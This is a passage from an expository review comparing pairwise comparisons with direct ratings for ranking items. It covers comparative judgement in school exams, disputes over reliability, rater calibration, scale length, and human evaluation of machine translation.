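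Psychologists still disagree about the model. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, accept that it predicts most of the classic results about people's answers, but not their response times. They also found that people are more accurate after a large jump between items, and thought the model could not predict this without failing elsewhere. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this effect, though it underestimates its size. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, accept that people need some long-term knowledge of the categories when the items are unevenly spaced. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against the model. The first premise doesn't depend on who is right, because people do much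 better with pairs than with long series.

### How far tones tell us about preferences

The same gap is less certain for novels, partly because tones that differ only in pitch are unusually hard to identify. When experimenters varied tones in six ways at once, including loudness, duration and location, and listeners rated each aspect separately, the answers carried 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 tones. Novels differ in far more than six ways, and readers easily tell them apart. An overall score compresses all those differences into one number, which may bring the limit back, but we can't learn from experiments on tones whether it does.

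The tones in these experiments were also easy to distinguish in pairs, whereas a reader might pick novel B over novel C only 60% of the time. Only experiments that collect both ratings and choices from the same people can show whether the ratings are noisier in such cases.

Essays are also longer than the items Thurstone scaled. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) point out that people could take in his items, such as handwriting samples and short statements, almost at once. Someone comparing two essays has to remember the first while reading the second. They cite Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, who warns that the reader may then fall back on an internal standard, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

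Kelly and colleagues also object to the way supporters cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgements are comparisons of one thing with another. Laming added that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal". He thought people were better at comparing than at judging levels, but not good at either.

Even for tones, the evidence doesn't show that a choice is more informative than a rating. An answer that carries 2.5 bits gives more than twice as much information as a choice between two items, which carries at most one bit. Miller's review does show that people can't use most of a fine scale when the items differ in a single quality. So the first premise is well supported for simple sensations but is a reasonable guess for preferences.

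### When averages reverse an agreed order

The second premise relies much less on psychology. Suppose two teachers agree that essay A is better than B, and B better than C. The strict teacher would give them 60, 50 and 40 out of 100, and the lenient one 90, 85 and 80. To save time, the strict teacher marks only A and B, and the lenient one marks only B and C.

| Essay | Strict teacher | Lenient teacher | Average |
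|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | – | 60 |
| B | 50 | 85 | 67.5 |
| C | – | 80 | 80 |

The averages put C first and A last, the reverse of the order both teachers believe in. Kendall's tau is −1, even though neither teacher scored any two essays in the wrong order. If the school had instead asked each teacher which essay was better, the strict teacher would have picked A over B and the lenient one B over C, and the two answers together would have given the right order.

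The school could also fix the problem without abandoning marks. If it assigns teachers to essays at random and collects many marks for each essay, differences in leniency will average out. But this takes a lot of marking. If teachers' leniency varies with a standard deviation of 10 marks, and each essay has two randomly chosen markers, then the gap between the average marks of two equally good essays will have a standard deviation of 10 marks from leniency alone. Alternatively, the school can adjust the marks using essay B, which both teachers marked. The lenient teacher gave B 35 more marks than the strict one did, so subtracting 35 from the lenient teacher's marks gives C a 45 and restores the correct order. This works well only if the lenient teacher is about equally generous to every essay.

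Comparisons need the same overlap to keep the comparison graph connected. They also don't remove disagreements about what makes an essay good. If one teacher cares mostly about spelling and the other about argument, they will judge essays differently whether the school asks for ratings or comparisons.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Alastair Pollitt, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, brought these ideas to school exams in England. In comparative judgement, a teacher reads two pieces of work and says which is better, without a mark scheme. Many teachers do this for many pairs, and a model like Bradley–Terry converts their choices into a scale. An exam board can set grade boundaries on that scale.

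Pollitt's reasoning is a version of the third premise. Richard Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, quotes Pollitt's argument that a teacher who marks against a written description of a grade has to imagine or remember other work at that level. Different teachers will imagine different work. But when a teacher compares two pieces directly, Pollitt says, "the judge's standard cancels out". Kimbell also cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that experts know more than they can put into words. A good teacher may recognise the better essay without being able to write a mark scheme that picks it out.

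Kimbell's team at Goldsmiths, University of London, tried the method in 2006 with 20 portfolios of known quality. Six judges made 40 comparisons each, and the resulting order correlated with the original at 0.89. The judges spent much of their time waiting for each other's portfolios, so the team moved the work online.

The online version used Pollitt's adaptive comparative judgement, in which software chooses each pair using the results so far. The first pairs are random. For the next few rounds, the software matches pieces that have won equally often, as in many chess tournaments. After that, it estimates a score for every piece at the end of each round and pairs pieces with similar scores, because a predictable result adds little information.

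If one piece has a probability p of beating the other, the information in the result is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is a half. Judges find such close pairs difficult, so Pollitt aimed for odds of two to one, which give about 90% of the maximum information.

In the main trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs. Each portfolio was the product of seven hours' work by a pupil. Pollitt calculated a reliability of 0.95, which is very high for a school exam. Kelly and colleagues cite an overview of 16 comparative judgement exercises between 1998 and 2015, with reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99. They say these are higher than examiners typically achieve when marking essays with a mark scheme.

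### The dispute over reliability

These figures are values of a statistic called scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in the scores reflects real differences between the pieces:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error / variance of the estimated scores).

In the portfolio trial, the standard deviation of the scores was about 4.45 times the typical standard error, so the reliability was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95. The formula is unsound if anything other than real differences between portfolios and random measurement error has spread the scores out.

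Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, argued that adaptive pairing artificially spreads out the essays' estimated scores. In their simulations, it produced reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data. To see how this could happen, suppose judges compare 100 equally good essays by tossing a coin every time. After four rounds, about six essays will have won every comparison by luck. The software ranks these essays highest and from then on pairs them mostly with other lucky essays. They win about half of these comparisons, just as they would if all the essays in this group were equally good and better than the rest. They are rarely paired with the unlucky essays, which would have beaten them half the time and exposed the mistake. The reliability formula then counts the gap between lucky and unlucky essays as real. With random pairs, later results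 would gradually close this gap.

One check is to have two separate teams judge the same work. If the reliability is really 0.95, and the teams agree about what makes the work good, their scores should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell describes two studies of mathematics assessment in which the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the reported reliabilities of around 0.9. But when two teams judged essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification, the correlation was only 0.64, although the reported reliability was 0.95. Adaptive pairing may not explain all of that gap, because the teams may have disagreed about what makes an essay good.

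A more direct test, reported in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, used 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. One group of examiners judged the essays in adaptive pairs, and another judged them in random pairs. Reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive pairs and 0.72 for the random pairs. Examiners then compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, which showed how much adaptive pairing had inflated the spread of scores. Correcting for this reduced the adaptive reliability to 0.84. But the scores from the random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with outside measures, so the higher reliability did not mean that the adaptive scores were closer to the truth.

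Rangel-Smith and Lynch, researchers at the company that ran the adaptive software, confirmed in 2018 that the reliability statistic was too high in early rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended pairing essays whose scores differ by at least 1.5 on the log-odds scale, and not trusting the statistic until at least 15 rounds were complete. Kimbell, whose team had developed the method, asked Bramley whether these recommendations met his objection. Bramley agreed that they would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble.

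The fix gives up much of the information that adaptive pairing was meant to gain. With a gap of 1.5, the better essay wins about 82% of the time, and the result carries about 60% as much information as a comparison between equally good essays. If the essays' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs carry about 50% on average. Kimbell answers that software can use more or less adaptivity as the situation requires. That is reasonable, but on these figures the safe amount of adaptivity yields only slightly more information than random pairing.

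Even a correct reliability figure may not show that comparing is better than marking. In the portfolio trial, each portfolio took part in about 19 comparisons, whereas one or two examiners usually mark an exam script. Averaging also makes marks more reliable. If a single mark has a reliability of 0.65, the average of five independent marks has a reliability of 0.9 by the standard formula. So some of the advantage in the published figures probably comes from using more judges, and a fair test has to give both formats the same amount of examiners' time.

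### What the recent studies add

In the largest review so far, *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) collected 101 sets of comparative judgement data from a range of disciplines. They examined scale separation reliability alongside split-halves reliability, which researchers get by dividing the judges into two groups and checking how well the groups' scores agree. They conclude that scale separation reliability is a usable guide to agreement between judges, but that researchers should require at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

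They also find that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. An earlier review of 49 assessments, Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues' *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, also found that reliability depends on the number of comparisons, but it put the number needed higher, at 10 to 14 per item for a reliability of 0.7 and 25 to 37 for 0.9.

Judges can agree and still be wrong, however. Some supporters of comparative judgement argue that agreement among many experts is the best available evidence that one essay is better than another. Kelly and colleagues reply that expert agreement isn't enough for every use of the method, and that its supporters have relied on the authority of Thurstone and Laming without showing that their theories apply to long essays. In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) answered by summarising a decade of research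 on validity and reliability. This is the right kind of answer, because the method could work well even if the psychological theory behind it were wrong, but it has to show that the judges rewarded the right qualities in the essays.

A recent study of law exams gives some reason for doubt. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) asked nine examiners at a Norwegian university to compare 107 papers that the university had already graded. The examiners used the successor to Pollitt's software and made about 15 comparisons per paper. Reliability was 0.85 in one course and 0.89 in the other. More than 90% of the papers received a grade within one step of the original, but fewer than half received the same grade.

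The mismatches alone don't count heavily against comparisons. A single examiner had given most of the original grades, which must contain some errors, and some grades changed only because of where the course coordinators drew the new boundaries. More worryingly, a review of papers on which the two methods disagreed found that the comparisons had often favoured well-organised, readable papers over those with deeper legal reasoning. The examiners' own comments suggested the same preference, and the examiners had typically spent little time on each decision.

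Like the novel's handsome cover, readability biases responses in a way that comparisons can't cancel, and it can even raise reliability if all the examiners favour it. The study doesn't show that marking is free of the same bias, and examiners with more time might have read more carefully. *Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2026) proposes a theory of how judges decide under such constraints and offers an open platform for testing it.

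## The case for direct rating

Supporters of direct rating first point to the number of questions, since d items need d ratings but form d(d − 1)/2 pairs. A researcher can skip most of the pairs, but she then needs a model such as Bradley–Terry to account for some items facing stronger opponents than others. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model's scores are hard to interpret when researchers rank translation systems this way, and that a simple average is enough with ratings.

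Ratings can also show that every item is bad. On Zouhar and colleagues' scale, a score of 20% or less means that a translation is unusable and someone has to start again. A translator who sees three unusable translations can rate all three 20% or less, whereas choosing between them would only show which is the least bad.

Scores from different sessions are easy to combine. If a reader scores ten novels in spring and ten others in autumn, the researcher can sort all twenty into one list without asking the reader to compare any spring novel with an autumn one. Scores also show, to some extent, how strongly the reader prefers one novel to another.

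All of this depends on raters using the scale the same way as each other and from one session to the next. Supporters of rating accept that raters often don't, but think statistical methods can correct much of the difference.

### How an impression becomes a score

Thurstone's idea of a varying impression extends to ratings through the law of categorical judgement. The rater divides the line of possible impressions into as many sections as the scale has points, so a five-point scale needs four boundaries, or thresholds, t₁ to t₄. She gives an item the score of whichever section her impression of it falls in. If her impressions of the item have mean S and standard deviation σ, the chance that she gives a score of k or lower is

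P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((tₖ − S) / σ).

In the general form of the law, the thresholds can vary from one occasion to the next. The version statisticians use most, the ordinal probit model, fixes them and usually sets σ to 1.

Suppose three readers have the same opinion of a novel, with S = 1, but put their thresholds in different places.

| Reader | Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
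| Typical | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1% | 6% | 24% | 38% | 31% |
| Strict | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| Avoids extremes | −2.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 0% | 7% | 24% | 62% | 7% |

The researcher can invert the formula to find distances, as Thurstone did with choices. If the typical reader would give one novel a 5 on 31% of occasions and another on 7%, the corresponding normal deviates are −0.5 and −1.5, so the novels are one standard deviation apart. The unit is again the standard deviation of the noise.

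The chance of a rating above k, Φ((S − tₖ) / σ), has the same form as the chance that a reader prefers the item to another whose score is tₖ. A five-point rating is therefore like four comparisons at once between the item and the reader's own thresholds. This lets ratings place items above or below "acceptable", but it also makes them depend on how each reader uses the scale. If one reader gives every novel a low rating, the novels may be poor or her thresholds may be high. The researcher can only tell which if other people have rated the same novels, or if the scale has labels that everyone reads the same way.

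### Correcting for scale use

The most flexible correction gives each rater her own thresholds and estimates them together with the items' scores. Simpler models give each rater one number, for leniency, or two, for leniency and for how widely she spreads her scores. A researcher can make the two-number correction without fitting a model, by standardising each rater's scores:

standardised score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation.

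This works very well for the two raters who scored all five novels earlier. The lenient rater's scores of 95, 90, 88, 80 and 70 become 1.19, 0.62, 0.39, −0.53 and −1.67. The harsh rater's scores of 60, 50, 45, 30 and 10 become 1.20, 0.63, 0.34, −0.52 and −1.66. Their original scores for novel E were 60 points apart, but their converted scores nearly match for all five novels.

But standardising assumes that all raters saw equally good items. In the earlier mismatch, the lenient rater had read only D and E, and the harsh one only A, B and C. Their standardised scores are 1 and −1 for D and E, and 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07 for A, B and C. The pooled order is A, D, B, E, C, with a tau of 0.4, which is better than the −0.2 from the raw scores. However, D ranks above B only because it was the better of two weak novels. A rater with two items always gets 1 and −1, however far apart her original scores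 were, and a rater with one item has no standard deviation to divide by.

Assigning items at random helps only if each rater gets enough of them. Suppose the true quality of conference papers varies with a standard deviation of 15 marks, and each reviewer scores nine papers. The average quality of a reviewer's batch then varies by chance with a standard deviation of 15/√9, or 5 marks. Subtracting each reviewer's mean removes both her leniency and this real difference between batches. So if leniency has a standard deviation below 5 marks, the correction adds more error than it removes.

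Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, whose team tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah blame small samples for some of these failures. A reviewer who scores three papers on a five-point scale supplies three numbers, but a full threshold model needs four parameters just to describe that reviewer. Researchers can still fit the model by assuming that reviewers have similar thresholds, but with so few scores the assumption largely determines the result.

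A linear correction may also not fit a rater's scale. Wang and Shah imagine two reviewers, A and B, where A's 0.2 means the same as B's 0.1 and A's 0.3 means the same as B's 0.9. A straight line through those two points would convert A's 0.4 to 1.7, on a scale that ends at 1. And if two groups of raters have no items in common, we can't tell from their scores whether one group was stricter or had worse items, just as we can't rank novels against cookbooks when no comparisons connect them.

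### Scores beat rankings even without a correction

When researchers can't correct the scores, many keep only each rater's ranking of her items. Wang and Shah proved that this discards useful information, no matter how strangely raters use the scale.

The simplest case has two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores one item, assigned by a fair coin flip. Reviewer 1 turns an item's true value x into a score f₁(x), and reviewer 2 turns it into f₂(x). These functions can be anything, even chosen by an adversary, as long as each reviewer always gives a better item a higher score. Since neither reviewer has compared the two items, someone who keeps only the rankings has to guess which item is better, and will be right half the time.

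Picking the item with the higher score doesn't reliably do better. If reviewer 2 is so generous that his lowest score exceeds reviewer 1's highest, his item always wins, and it is the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that every fixed rule can fail in some such way. Their solution is to pick the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2,

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and w is any function that rises steadily from 0 or more towards 1, such as gap / (1 + gap). The rule picks almost at random when the scores are close, and trusts them more as they move apart.

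Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3, reviewer 1 reports true values, and reviewer 2 adds 1.

- If reviewer 1 gets the better item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The gap of 0.5 favours the wrong item, which the rule picks with probability 2/3. It is right 33% of the time.
- If reviewer 2 gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The gap of 1.5 favours the right item, and the rule is right 80% of the time.

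Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right about 57% of the time. The misleading gap is smaller because reviewer 2's generosity has to overcome the real difference between the items, whereas in the other case the two add together. The proof generalises this. Both reviewers score the better item higher than they would score the worse one, so f₁(better) + f₂(better) > f₁(worse) + f₂(worse). Rearranging gives

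[f₁(better) − f₂(worse)] + [f₂(better) − f₁(worse)] > 0.

The brackets contain the better item's lead under each assignment. If one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger in magnitude, and w is greater for the larger gap.

The same rule extends to more people and longer lists. When many people each score one of two web designs, Wang and Shah pair up the scores at random, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote. This always does better than guessing, whereas comparing means or medians can do no better than guessing, however many people take part. For a longer list, they assume that each reviewer scores a randomly assigned pair of items. They start from an order that fits all the reviewers' rankings, then use the scores to decide between neighbours whose order the rankings leave open. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, this has a better chance of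 recovering the whole order than any method that uses rankings alone.

The guarantee sets no minimum size for the advantage. If reviewer 2 adds 100 points instead of 1, the rule in the example is right only 50.002% of the time. The rule also performs badly when the reviewers are well calibrated. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, it was right about 62% of the time when both reviewers reported true values, although simply picking the higher score would have been right every time. When one reviewer added a point, it was right about 55% of the time. Few editors would want to reject a paper partly by chance for so small a gain.

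The main results also assume that each person's scores contain no noise, though the guarantee for two items still holds when they do. Wang and Shah restrict their claim to careful work such as peer review. They accept that in quick online tasks people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and that rankings are often easier and faster to collect.

Most importantly, the proof compares two ways of using the same reviewers' judgements, not two ways of collecting them. If the editor could show both papers to one of these noiseless reviewers, a single comparison would be enough to rank them correctly. So the result is a good reason to keep existing scores, and a reason to collect scores when nobody can see both items. It doesn't show that a researcher who can arrange comparisons should ask for scores instead.

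### How many points should a scale have?

On a scale with too few points, a single rater's scores contain many ties. If she uses each of k points equally often on a long list, about one pair in k will tie, so a two-point scale ties about half of the pairs and a ten-point scale about a tenth.

Averaging over many raters breaks these ties, because in the threshold model a better item has a higher chance of a high score on any scale. A scale with fewer points requires more raters. With the typical reader's thresholds from the table above, about 110 five-point ratings of an item in the middle of the scale estimate S as precisely as 100 exact readings of her impressions would. A two-point scale with its threshold in the middle requires about 157. For an item two standard deviations above the middle, the five-point scale requires about 156 ratings and the two-point scale about 760, because 98%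 of the two-point answers are the same. These figures treat the thresholds as known and assume that extra points don't make the task harder.

Experiments with real people have found similar results. *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems* (Cena, Gena and colleagues, 2017) reviews several. Preston and Colman (2000) tested scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101, and found that scores were least reliable and least valid on scales with two, three or four points. People preferred seven, nine or ten points, although they found the shortest scales quicker to use. Weng (2004) found that people's scores were more stable from one test to the next when the scale had more options. Other studies in the review suggest that the best number of points depends on what people are rating.

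Changing the scale can also change the answers, so it is risky to combine ratings from sessions that used different scales. Lim (2008) asked 137 people to rate their happiness on several scales and converted the results to 11 points. The average was higher on the 11-point scale than on the 4-point and 7-point scales, but not significantly different from the average on the 5-point scale. In an earlier experiment by Cena and colleagues, 40% of ratings were far from the values a proportional conversion would have given.

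Some models do favour fewer options. In *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016) assume that each person has an exact opinion from 0 to 100 but reports only which of k equal bands it falls in. The researcher numbers the bands from 0 to k − 1, averages the answers and rescales the result to 0–100. Suppose half the raters think an item deserves 30 and the other half 60, so the true average is 45.

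- With two bands, the answers are 0 and 1. They average 0.5, which converts to 50, an error of 5.
- With three bands, the answers are again 0 and 1, but the top band is now 2. The average of 0.5 converts to 25, an error of 20.

It is fairly uncommon for a two-option scale to give the smallest error. Ganzfried and Yusuf simulated 100,000 items with randomly generated opinions and compared scales with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 options. Ten options gave the smallest error for 53% of the items, and two options did so for 5.6%. The average error was 0.19 with ten options and 1.32 with two.

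Two options did much better against ten when the simulated raters avoided the ends of the longer scale. With the ten bands numbered 0 to 9, two options won 32% of the time when raters used only 3 to 6, and 93% of the time when they used only 3 to 7. The results differ because the second range is lopsided. If opinions are evenly spread, it raises the average answer from 4.5 to 4.8, while the first range leaves it at 4.5.

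This matters less for rankings. Ganzfried and Yusuf measure how far each item's average is from the truth, but a shift that raises every item by a similar amount barely changes the order. The raters in their model also make no random errors, so it can't show whether people answer more consistently with fewer options. Based on the evidence from real people, a scale of five to ten points is sensible for most purposes.

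### Machine translation

WMT, an annual machine translation evaluation in which people judge the output of competing systems, has used both formats on a large scale. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators first scored fluency and adequacy on five-point scales, then from about 2007 ranked five translations of the same text instead, because this improved agreement.

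WMT tried direct assessment alongside ranking in 2016 and made it the official method the next year. In direct assessment, a person scores one translation from 0 to 100, usually by comparing it with a human translation. Annotators then need to know only one language, which makes it easier to hire them online. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, gave this as one reason for the change. Another was that direct assessment took half the annotation time, on a conservative estimate. The systems' scores under the two methods correlated at between 0.92 and 0.997 in seven language pairs, so switching seemed to lose little.

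The evidence was only suggestive. Direct assessment found nearly as many significant differences between systems as ranking did, but WMT had merged identical translations only for the ranking, and Graham herself called the comparison unfair. A high correlation is also easiest to achieve when some systems are much better than others, so it is weak evidence that either method can separate systems of similar quality.

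Song and colleagues report that as machine translation systems improved, direct assessment began to rank high-quality human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT responded by adopting a more detailed rating method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), rather than returning to ranking. Professional translators mark each error and its severity, and a formula converts the errors into a score. A later method, error span annotation, keeps the marking but asks the translator for the final score, from 0 to 100. *Pearmut* (2026) describes evaluation software that includes both error span annotation and direct assessment.

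Song and colleagues tested whether comparison improves on MQM. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways: by applying MQM to one translation at a time, by applying MQM to two translations side by side, and by choosing the better of two or calling them about the same. The researchers measured how much the translators agreed on which translation in each pair was better, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

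| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, one at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| MQM, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choice between two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement was low throughout, and choosing between translations improved it only slightly. The best results came from translators who saw both translations but assessed each one separately, and these translators were also much more consistent. When two translations contained the same error, translators working from Chinese marked it the same way 27% of the time if they saw one translation at a time and 68% if they saw both. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing the other translation, which a rating interface can also show.

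The method made little difference to the final rankings. All three methods put nine of ten pairs of systems in the same order. On the tenth, the other two agreed, but simple choice showed no significant difference. Simple choice cost about a third less than MQM, but produced more ties and was less able to detect small differences. Song and colleagues collected the one-at-a-time MQM data in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so some of the improvement may come from the translators' extra experience. They also compared simple choice only with MQM, which is far more laborious than direct assessment, so the study doesn't show how simple choice compares with a quick score.

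Zouhar and colleagues showed professional translators up to four translations at once and had them score each from 0 to 100. With three on screen, two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average, compared with 20 when they saw one at a time. The human translation rose from fifth place to third among the ten sets of translations. Showing a better translation alongside it lowered a translation's score by only about half a point.

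The absolute scores depended on the display. All ten sets scored between 5 and 11 points higher when translators saw them two at a time than when they saw them singly. If a researcher had collected half of the scores with each display and pooled them, the weakest system, which scored 69 in pairs, would have come close to one that scored 71 alone but 78 in pairs. Researchers can therefore safely combine scores from different sessions only if both the rater and the interface stayed the same.

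A single score also doesn't show how much each quality contributed to it. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that different rating methods rank the same systems differently, because each gives more weight to some aspects of quality than to others. Comparisons have the same problem, since someone choosing between two translations must also weigh accuracy against style. Separate scores for accuracy and style would at least let the researcher choose the weights openly.

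## Which format makes fewer errors per judgement

Nobody knew the true order of the translations, so Song and colleagues could only measure how often the translators agreed. Some other experiments use items with a known order, such as circles of different sizes, so researchers can count errors directly.

Agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy. If two people judge a pair independently, and each has a probability p of being right, they agree with probability

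p² + (1 − p)².

If two people each independently judge a pair correctly with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is about 0.8 when p is 0.89, but also when a shared bias lowers p to 0.11. If people agree more in one format, that format may have less noise or a stronger shared bias. People whose tastes differ can also disagree without anyone making an error.

### Tasks with a known answer

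In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah and colleagues gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They randomly assigned each worker to a rating version or a comparison version. Workers in the rating version answered every question with a number, such as the percentage of a box that a circle filled. Workers in the comparison version saw the questions in pairs and picked the one in each pair with the larger answer.

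Shah and colleagues counted errors in the ratings by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions and checking whether the larger number went with the larger true value. A tie counted as half an error. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), they published revised figures for the five tasks that had known answers, which changed the errors for ratings but not for comparisons.

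| Share of pairs in the wrong order | Comparisons | Ratings (2014) | Ratings (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 29% |
| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 42% |

Comparisons produced fewer errors in all five tasks in both years' figures. But the most striking result of 2014, a 29-point gap for distances, shrank to 3 points in 2015. The average error for ratings fell from 32% to 25%, compared with 19% for comparisons. In the 2015 figures, most of the advantage comes from the circles and the piano notes. The 4-point gap for ages could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 3 points if each worker judged five pairs of photographs.

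Differences in leniency between raters did not cause these errors, because Shah and colleagues only compared numbers from the same worker. The experiment therefore tests whether people judge differences more accurately than levels, and for circles and notes they clearly do. However, the comparison version also presented the two items together, and in machine translation most of the benefit seemed to come from seeing both items rather than from choosing between them.

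The other two tasks, which were closer to preferences, asked workers to judge advertising taglines for a product and the relevance of images to a search for "Internet". Neither task had a known answer, so Shah and colleagues reported how often workers disagreed with each other. For taglines, the 2014 figures were 29% for comparisons and 31% for ratings, but the 2015 figures were 44% and 42%, which slightly favours ratings. For relevance, workers disagreed less on comparisons in both years, with 22% against 27% in 2014 and 31% against 35% in 2015. So the evidence for comparisons is weakest on the tasks most like ranking novels.

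Workers also finished the comparison version sooner in every task. For the circles, the median time was 98 seconds, compared with 181 for the rating version. But the comparison version required one answer for each pair of questions instead of two, so the time per answer may have been similar.

### Why sorting the scores isn't the same as asking for choices

One might expect ratings to be at least as good as comparisons in every task. A researcher can always turn scores into an order by sorting them, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality says that processing data can't add information. If X is the true order, Y the scores, and Z anything the researcher works out from the scores alone, then

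information in Z about X ≤ information in Y about X.

The theorem applies to an order the researcher gets by sorting the scores, but not to a choice the person makes herself. That choice is a separate measurement with its own noise, because she doesn't make it by looking up the scores she would have written down.

Suppose two items are one unit apart, and the noise in each of a person's scores has a standard deviation of 1.5. The noise in the difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.1, and ranking the items by score gives the right order 68% of the time. If she instead compares the items directly, and the noise in that judgement has a standard deviation of 1, she is right 84% of the time. No analysis of the two scores can match that accuracy.

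The inequality would imply that direct rating is better if people chose between two items by first scoring both in their heads, with the same noise as when they write the scores down. Their choices would then be exactly as error-prone as sorted scores and would carry less information. Shah and colleagues take their results as evidence that people don't choose this way.

Fewer errors per answer still don't make comparisons the better format overall, since each choice carries at most one bit. (Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much less noise comparisons need in order to make up for this.)

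### From single answers to a recovered order

Shah and colleagues then tested how well a few workers' answers recover the truth. They drew five workers at random from each format, fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons, and estimated each item's value directly from the numerical answers. They repeated this 100 times for three tasks. The other four tasks were unsuitable because two had no known answer, workers in the circle task had each seen different circles, and the comparison graph for the photographs was disconnected.

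They measured rank accuracy and squared error. To compute the squared error, they rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1, then averaged the squared differences.

| Task | Tau, comparisons | Tau, ratings | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.547 | 0.085 | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.513 | 0.304 | 0.444 | 0.508 |
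| Number of misspelled words | 0.277 | 0.129 | 0.358 | 0.350 |

Comparisons gave a more accurate order than ratings in all three tasks. For the piano notes, 76% of pairs were in the right order with comparisons (a tau of 0.513) and 65% with ratings.

In the spelling task, ratings had a slightly lower squared error than comparisons, by 0.008. Shah and colleagues explain that the two formats were similarly noisy in this task, so the extra detail in a rating outweighed the small reduction in errors from using comparisons. The explanation is sensible, but the difference is tiny compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for ratings), so it would be safer to call the result a draw.

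The result for distances is harder to believe. A tau of 0.085 means five workers' combined ratings put only 54% of pairs in the right order, yet the 2015 figures imply that a single worker's ratings got about 80% right. The reanalysis probably used the same ratings that produced the 46% error rate in 2014. The piano notes are therefore better evidence in favor of comparisons, even though the gap between the two formats is smaller there.

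*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) also found a large advantage for comparisons when workers helped to sort 40 squares by size. In the comparison format, workers ordered groups of five or ten squares, and the researchers took a majority vote of at least five answers on every pair. This recovered the true order. In the rating format, five workers scored each square from 1 to 7, with ten sample squares on screen for context. Sorting by the average score gave a tau of only 0.78.

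The short scale doesn't explain much of this gap. Someone who made no errors and spread the squares evenly over the seven points would have scored about 0.94 on the version of tau that corrects for ties. Averaging five people's scores should also have broken many ties, so most of the gap must be due to errors.

But with groups of five, the comparisons took 78 tasks, while the ratings took only eight. Each square appeared in about ten groups, so workers looked at it roughly ten times as often as in the rating version. A perfect order from that much work is evidence that comparisons can be very accurate, but it doesn't show how often a single answer is wrong. According to the paper, ratings worked just as well as comparisons on a much more subjective task, judging how flattering film stills were to the actors in them.

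### Estimating the lengths of bars

*Testing the accuracy enhancement of pairwise comparisons by a Monte Carlo experiment* (Koczkodaj, 1998) examined errors in estimated size rather than order. Students saw between three and six bars of random length on a screen. They first estimated each bar's percentage of the total length, then saw the same bars two at a time and estimated how many times longer one was than the other.

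A program put these ratios in a table and converted them into lengths. If the ratios are all correct for n bars, multiplying the table by the list of true lengths gives the same list multiplied by n, so the lengths are an eigenvector of the table. When the ratios were slightly inconsistent, the program used the table's main eigenvector as its estimate of the lengths.

Koczkodaj chose random lengths because an earlier test by Thomas Saaty, who popularised this method, had favoured comparisons. Saaty's shapes had areas such as 23.4% and 9.6% of the total, which people are unlikely to guess exactly. But many ratios between them were close to round numbers such as 2 and 5, which people often guess.

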